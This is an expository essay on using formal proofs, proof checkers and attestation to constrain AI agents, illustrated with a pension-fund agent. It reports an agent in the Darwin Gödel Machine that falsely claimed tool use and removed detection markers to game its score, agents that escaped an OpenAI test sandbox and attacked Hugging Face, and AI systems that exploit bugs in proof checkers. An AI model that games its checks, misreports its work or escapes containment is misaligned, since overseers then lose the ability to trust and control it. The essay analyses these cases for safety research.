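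The most widely discussed results were in mathematics. In early August 2026, OpenAI published its model Astra's solutions to ten long-standing problems, with Lean proofs. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contains a "sorry". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model produced the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

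On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew them because of a wrong sign in one proof, and it also revised fourteen others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*).

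About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the results without Lean proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers have to find these errors unaided in hundreds of papers, some of which another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, described as AI slop. When a result has a Lean proof, a machine can check the logic while readers concentrate on what the theorem states.

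Formalising can also be quicker than finding the argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. Those 17 hours include writing the Lean proof, so running the checker must have taken less.

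The same result shows why a reader should rely on the formal proof rather than a description of it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution. A similar mismatch would do little harm in proof-carrying code, because the kernel uses the program it is about to run to work out what must be proved, and doesn't use the designer's explanation.

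For someone reading an agent's code, the important change is that refusing unproved programs has become more practical. When proofs took person-years, this rule would have excluded nearly all useful software. If a model can write most proofs in hours, a reader can ask for one more often and take its absence more seriously. The agent may even write the proof of its own safety, since a sound checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them. Even with AI, some programs have no proof to find, and people or programs still have to write and read the specification.

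### Programs that change themselves

A proof about an agent's current code doesn't cover the code it will have after it rewrites itself, unless the proof also covers the rewriting. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, requires a proof for every change to its code. It starts with a program for interacting with its environment, a formal description of itself and that environment, and a measure of success. While that program runs, another part of the machine searches for proofs. The machine replaces some of its code, possibly including the proof search itself, only when it finds a proof that making the change now will lead to a higher expected score than continuing to search.

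Apart from the logical difficulties that Fallenstein and Soares found, this condition is extremely hard to meet. To prove that a change is an improvement, the machine needs a description of the world accurate enough to prove how well different programs would do in it. Programmers almost never have such a proof when they improve software.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, replaces the proof with tests. The system starts with one agent that writes software using a language model that stays the same. It repeatedly chooses an agent from its collection, has it edit its own code, and runs the new version on programming tasks. New versions that still work join the collection even if they score lower, because they may lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software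 problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark.

No Gödel machine would have been able to prove that these changes were improvements. But the researchers also found that accepting changes based on test results can go wrong. Some agents falsely reported using tools. The researchers had the system try to correct this, and measured progress with a function that checked the agents' logs for certain markers. One new version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. This left false reports possible but prevented the function from detecting them.

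Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, returns to proofs but requires them to establish much less. Her design has a system that can change, a *proposer* that suggests changes, and a *gate* that accepts a change only if it comes with the right evidence. The proposer can be an untrusted language model, since only the gate has to be reliable.

In her main example, the system is an interpreter for a small language in which 1 + 2 is written (+ 1 2). The interpreter stores its rule for applying operations as ordinary data, which a running program can replace. The gate requires a Lean proof that the new rule is a *conservative extension* of the original language, meaning that it may add abilities but must not change existing results.

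One proposal gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number. At first (2 3 4) has no result, because 2 isn't an operation. Under the new rule it means 2 × 3 × 4, or 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The proposal comes with a valid proof, so the gate accepts it. Another proposal would double every numerical result, which would turn (+ 1 2) into 6. It isn't a conservative extension, so no valid proof can exist, and the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

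Every admitted change preserves the original results, so any sequence of them does too, and nobody has to predict which changes the proposer will think of. Gumbau Mezquita recommended that self-modifying agents wait in this way. The gate's own rules can also change, but only through another gate one level up. Lean's checker stays the same at every level, so the agent never has to vouch for a new proof system, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

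Conservative extension is a sensible rule for a programming language, but it would suit the pension fund's agent less well. It would stop the agent from correcting a mistake in its original code, because the correction would change an existing result. And it would allow new instructions to do almost anything that the old language didn't cover. A gate for the fund would need a rule about payments instead. Amin's examples are also very small, and she presents the general theory as an open problem, including which systems and gates can't work together.

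Still, her approach avoids the Gödel machine's main weakness, because the gate doesn't check whether a change is an improvement. A designer could therefore use tests to judge improvement, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and require proof only that no version can make an unapproved payment. An agent that cheated on the tests might become worse at investing, but it still couldn't make an unapproved payment.

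### Where a neural network fits

In principle a network's weights can come with a proof like any other code, and some small networks already have one. The tools described earlier have verified networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. But nobody has come close to proving an interesting safety property of a large language model. Proofs that use an understanding of the weights, like those of Gross and colleagues, give stronger guarantees than testing, but *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that they don't yet scale to the models and problems it studies.

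Trained networks are hard to prove things about partly because of their size, and partly because training leaves no record of reasons. Necula and Lee could prove things about a program because its author had put the tag test there for a reason, and the proof followed that reason. If a network never suggests emptying the fund, its weights may contain a compact explanation, as the Alignment Research Center hopes, or the behaviour may depend on billions of small contributions that no short argument can summarise.

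Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the network out of the proof. The simplest way is to prove something about the code around the network. If the only route to the bank goes through a short program that checks for the trustees' approval, a proof about that program is enough, and it remains valid after someone retrains the network. But the proof can't show that the network's suggestions are good.

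The network can also produce outputs that come with proofs. The models of Amit and colleagues do this with answers, and an agent could do it with programs. Instead of choosing each trade, it might write a fixed set of trading rules for the coming month, along with a proof that these rules never risk more than 1% of the fund on one trade. The trustees' computer would check the proof and then run the rules without the network. The agent would be less able to respond to events, since it would have to wait for the next set of rules or prove a new one.

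Neither design shows whether the agent is honest or whether it will serve the fund well within the limits the proofs set. To judge either, the reader still has to rely on tests and on whatever people can learn from the weights.

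## What a checked proof of safety leaves open

Suppose the trustees' computer has checked a proof that the pension fund's agent never makes an unapproved payment. The fund could still lose its money to a payment that nobody approved. The specification might count a forged approval as an approval. The bank might carry out the same order twice, although the proof assumed it never does. The proof checker might have a fault, or the program that controls the account might not be the one the trustees read. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, say that a proof that a program has no exploit moves the risk elsewhere rather than removing it completely.

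*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives some evidence of where errors remain after verification. It examined three verified programs that keep copies of data on several computers, so that the service survives if one of them fails. The rules that keep the computers in agreement are notoriously hard to program, but a search of more than eight months found no mistake in how the programs followed them. The search did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code, typically only a few hundred lines long, that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

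The team studied only three research prototypes and didn't look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

### Gaps in the specification

One of the three programs, IronFleet, recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a bank that receives two copies of an order to pay £1,000 should pay it only once. But IronFleet's specification didn't require the program to handle duplicates this way, so when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the damaged program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their idea of correctness didn't include this requirement. They added a comment to the code saying so.

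The other specification bug was in a photo-sharing example. A check was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the announcement of a new photo could also see the photo. Instead it confirmed a second time that the announcement was there, so it could never fail.

Both mistakes could go unnoticed because they made the proof easier. If a specification requires something false, the proof fails and someone investigates, but requiring too little doesn't make the proof fail, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake.

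AI systems that write proofs have found mistakes of the first kind. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they found 23 faulty entries in two collections of exercises in verified programming. Nine had the wrong logic in their specification, and five left out a required condition on the inputs. But in *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library of statistical theory, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and restructuring its proofs until a person constructed counterexamples.

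Fonseca and colleagues suggest catching a specification that demands too little by breaking the program on purpose. Their tool disables parts of the code and runs the verification again. If the broken program still passes, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification has a gap. This method can find requirements that the programmer thought of and whoever wrote the specification forgot, but not requirements that neither of them thought of.

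### Two requirements compared

Some requirements are easy to state exactly once people have thought about them. Suppose the fund's agent may write files only in the directory `/fund/reports`. A first specification might require that the name of every file the agent writes begin with `/fund/reports/`. The agent could satisfy this and still write to `/fund/reports/../payments`, because the two dots mean "go up one level" and the name therefore leads to `/fund/payments`.

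A better specification refers to the file that changes, whatever name the agent uses for it: every write changes only a file inside `/fund/reports`. The designers can send all writing through one short procedure:

```
write_report:
    read a file name and some text
    find the file that the name really leads to
    if it is outside /fund/reports, refuse
    otherwise write the text to that file
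```

If the operating system ensures that no other program can redirect the name between the second line and the fourth, and the agent has no other way to write, a proof covers every input and every plan the agent might have. Two people who know the operating system will agree about whether a particular write breaks the rule.

"The agent never harms anyone" is hard to specify exactly. Suppose harm means leaving someone worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Then an agent that manages a fund can hardly trade at all, because whenever it sells shares that later rise, the fund's members are worse off than if it had kept them. If ordinary trading losses don't count, someone has to define "ordinary". The specification would also have to state how likely the harm must be and how far into the future to look, and describe people precisely enough for all of this to have an exact meaning. Nobody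 has proved that such a specification is impossible, but there is no agreed one to check a program against.

Specifying safety is difficult even when everything involved is software. In the online discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter accepts that a proof could show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter asks, however, how to specify that a program with ordinary internet access never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown fault in somebody's database. A ban on all outside effects would be easy to state, but it would make the program useless. A specification that allowed only harmless effects would have to describe every system the program might reach, including undiscovered faults.

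### Assumptions about the surroundings

A proof about a program that uses a network depends on assumptions about how the network behaves. All eleven shim-layer bugs came from a mismatch between the verified part's assumptions and what the code around it did.

For example, the program Chapar kept data consistent with a method that works only if the network delivers each message once, but it sent messages in a way that can lose or repeat them. A repeated old message could overwrite newer data, and a lost message could prevent a server from ever showing later updates. Another of the programs, Verdi, erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. One failure happened in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. The proof didn't cover memory use, and when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code that prepared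 its missing data ran out of space and crashed.

These proofs were all correct, but they were about a program running in slightly different surroundings from the real ones. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang, which would be a nuisance for a pension fund. Others could cause wrong results, which might be much worse.

### Faults in compilers, checkers and chips

If the proof is about source code, the compiler also belongs to the trusted base, because a faulty compiler can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers for three years with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning. In CompCert, the verified compiler, they found such errors only outside the verified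 part. After the developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no more. With proof-carrying code, the recipient checks a proof about the machine code itself and so doesn't need to trust the compiler.

A more recent test had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million runs of a compression program written and verified in Lean. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the ready-made code that compiled Lean programs rely on. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data.

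The proof checker may also be faulty. Lean's *kernel* is the part that checks proofs. A *soundness bug* in it would let someone prove a false statement, and from one false statement Lean can derive any other. Lean's developers fixed at least five such bugs between July and September 2026, although *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) had called them rare in December 2025. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers credit AI testing with finding the three they fixed in September.

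The other bug allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Ramana Kumar published the proof on 25 July, and both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. According to Lean's notes, Nanoda didn't have the same fault as Lean, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different fault in Nanoda. On 28 July, another programmer traced the trick to Lean's kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs.

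In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean apparently accepting a very short proof of a theorem whose real proof is very long. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text, so even a perfect kernel would not have prevented it.

An honest author is very unlikely to prove a false theorem by accidentally hitting one of these bugs, so they matter mainly when an untrusted agent supplies the proof of its own safety. The argument in the previous section, that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof, holds only if the checker is sound.

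Several different checkers are better than one. The Lean project's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a false proof that several versions of the official kernel accepted, while checkers that independently derived the relevant rule rejected it. Kumar's example shows that an attacker can sometimes defeat two checkers at once, but each additional checker makes this harder.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Lean's recommended check for dishonest proofs and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. The one betting that this will happen argues that training AI on proof-writing rewards any trick that gets past the checker. The other also expects AI systems to cheat, but thinks the tricks need conspicuous code, and that experts have so many ways to inspect a suspicious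 proof that at least one would show something abnormal.

A chip may not do what its manual describes. Random errors can change the contents of memory, and attackers have found ways to cause such changes on purpose. Designers can verify a chip's circuits too, but the manufactured chip may still differ from the design.

### Whether the disclosed code is the code that runs

The agents in an earlier section that read each other's code assumed it was genuine, but a reader of the pension fund agent's code needs some reason to believe that.

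Developers can offer a *reproducible build*, which means that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same machine code. The reader compiles the source and compares the result with the file the developer distributes. A match shows that the file corresponds to the source, provided the compiler translated the source faithfully. Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that a compiler can add hidden behaviour to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without any trace in their source code. The reader can compare an agent's weights directly, since they need no compiling. But neither comparison shows which program is running on somebody else's computer.

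In *remote attestation*, a special chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A distant reader checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one computed from the disclosed code and weights. If they match, the reader has good evidence that a chip of that type loaded that software.

Even with attestation, someone may have extracted the key from the chip, or exploited a bug to take over the program after it started. The owner may also run a second, undisclosed agent on another computer and let that one control the money. The bank can prevent this by rejecting any order without a signature that only the attested program can produce. Attestation gives the reader a reason to apply a proof about the disclosed program to the one that is running, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

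Dickson argues that people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot know whether a proof describes the system they are using, and that any guarantee about a deployed system would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Attestation partly solves this problem for software, but it depends on the chip's manufacturer and on keeping people from tampering with the chip, so some inspection is still necessary. Users can avoid most of the problem by running the program on their own computer, as in Necula and Lee's system, where the recipient runs the same copy it checked.

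### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still want to extend proofs to the most powerful AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence that provably meets requirements set by people, and argue that this is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled systems. They claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails" for them. An AI system that nobody understands would then have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

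*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. A *safety specification* defines, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

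Suppose the pension fund has £100 million in cash and shares, and its specification is that it never loses more than £10 million in one day. If the world model allows a share to lose at most half its value in a day, a short calculation proves that the fund is safe with up to £20 million in shares. If it holds that much and the shares fall by 60% in a day, the fund loses £12 million and the guarantee fails, although the proof contains no mistake. A more cautious model allows any share to become worthless. Under that model the fund may hold only £10 million in shares, and no fall in their price can break the guarantee. The members earn lower returns, however, because most of their money stays in cash.

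So the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. This calculation needed just one fact about shares, that their price can't fall below zero. Guarantees against the dangers that worry Tegmark and Omohundro would often need many facts about biology or human behaviour.

### Mars landers and DNA machines

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't a system of symbols. He points out that engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but the proof covered only certain internal errors in the programs, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no manufacturer sells one with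 a proof that it won't crash.

His hardest case is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He thinks predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulation, someone would have to measure the body's starting state, and a map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the same objection about biology and mentions a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

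One reply to Dickson accuses him of attacking a proposal that nobody made. The commenter quotes much narrower examples from the advocates' writing, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a list doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good defence of the narrow examples, but Dickson also quotes a proposal to keep the "risk of harmful applications" of any sequence below a set limit, and checking against a list of known pathogens can't ensure that for a new one.

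Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of the specific criticisms but drawing different conclusions. Like Melo and colleagues, he wants engineers to design systems so that they can be verified, and he would extend this to physical machines. He also argues that physicists already have exact laws for everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on those laws.

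*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's older objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. If Omohundro is right about the laws, this isn't the most pressing problem. Another commenter raised the seemingly more serious problem that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental laws. They use approximations that suit one application, fill the gaps with measurements, and add a large margin for whatever they left out. That usually works well, but it supports an estimate of the risk rather than a proof.

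Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro reported that experts expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and that year's results have largely confirmed that prediction. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would soon help much with modeling the world, measuring its present state, or writing specifications. Better theorem provers don't show that he was wrong about these.

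### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched to put these ideas into practice. Its Technical Area 1 develops tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In Technical Area 2, a dedicated team was to develop the AI capabilities that the method needs.

ARIA stopped the second phase of Technical Area 2 in late 2025, shortly before the deadline for applications. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leader says that, more likely than not, no team would have been selected. He had also come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the area as cancelled.

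The programme has since expanded its work on tools and turned to applications. ARIA first named cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely areas, and the updated plan concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann, now programme director, sets out the plan in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's surroundings there are mostly other programs, which have exact descriptions, but success there would not show that the method also works for biology.

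### Narrow proofs and a more capable agent

A proof that restricts each of an agent's actions holds however capable the agent is, just as the rules of chess apply to players of any strength. The procedure `write_report`, for example, stops an agent regardless of its intelligence.

Tests can miss vulnerabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on hacking exercises in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. As Kang and Kim recount, the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities and escaped through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A better AI tester might have found the vulnerabilities first, but Kang and Kim prove that if no algorithm can decide which programs have an exploit, any automatic search that always stops will miss exploits in infinitely many programs, however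 it chooses what to try.

A capable agent makes the unproved assumptions more dangerous. Verdi had a bug that let a user add extra commands to a request by putting a line break in the right place. Few people would do this by accident, so years of trouble-free service would be weak evidence of safety against an agent looking for such a gap.

Since nobody can list every harmful scheme, it is safer to specify what the agent may do, and how much of it. Suppose a proof shows that the agent can pay out at most £1 million a day, and that the payment system stops every evening until the trustees have compared the bank's records with their own. The agent can then pay out at most £1 million before the trustees check the records. Whoever writes the specification needs to understand payments and the bank, but doesn't need to foresee what the agent is planning. The agent might still persuade the trustees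 that a suspicious payment was legitimate, or lose far more through bad trades, but the trustees can use the proof to work out which routes remain open and watch those.

In the discussion with his critics, Omohundro says he wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that certain adversaries can't extract a cryptographic key. He doesn't claim to prove that a powerful AI will behave well. One commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, where none of these proofs would apply. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The long-term arrangements he hopes for require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.
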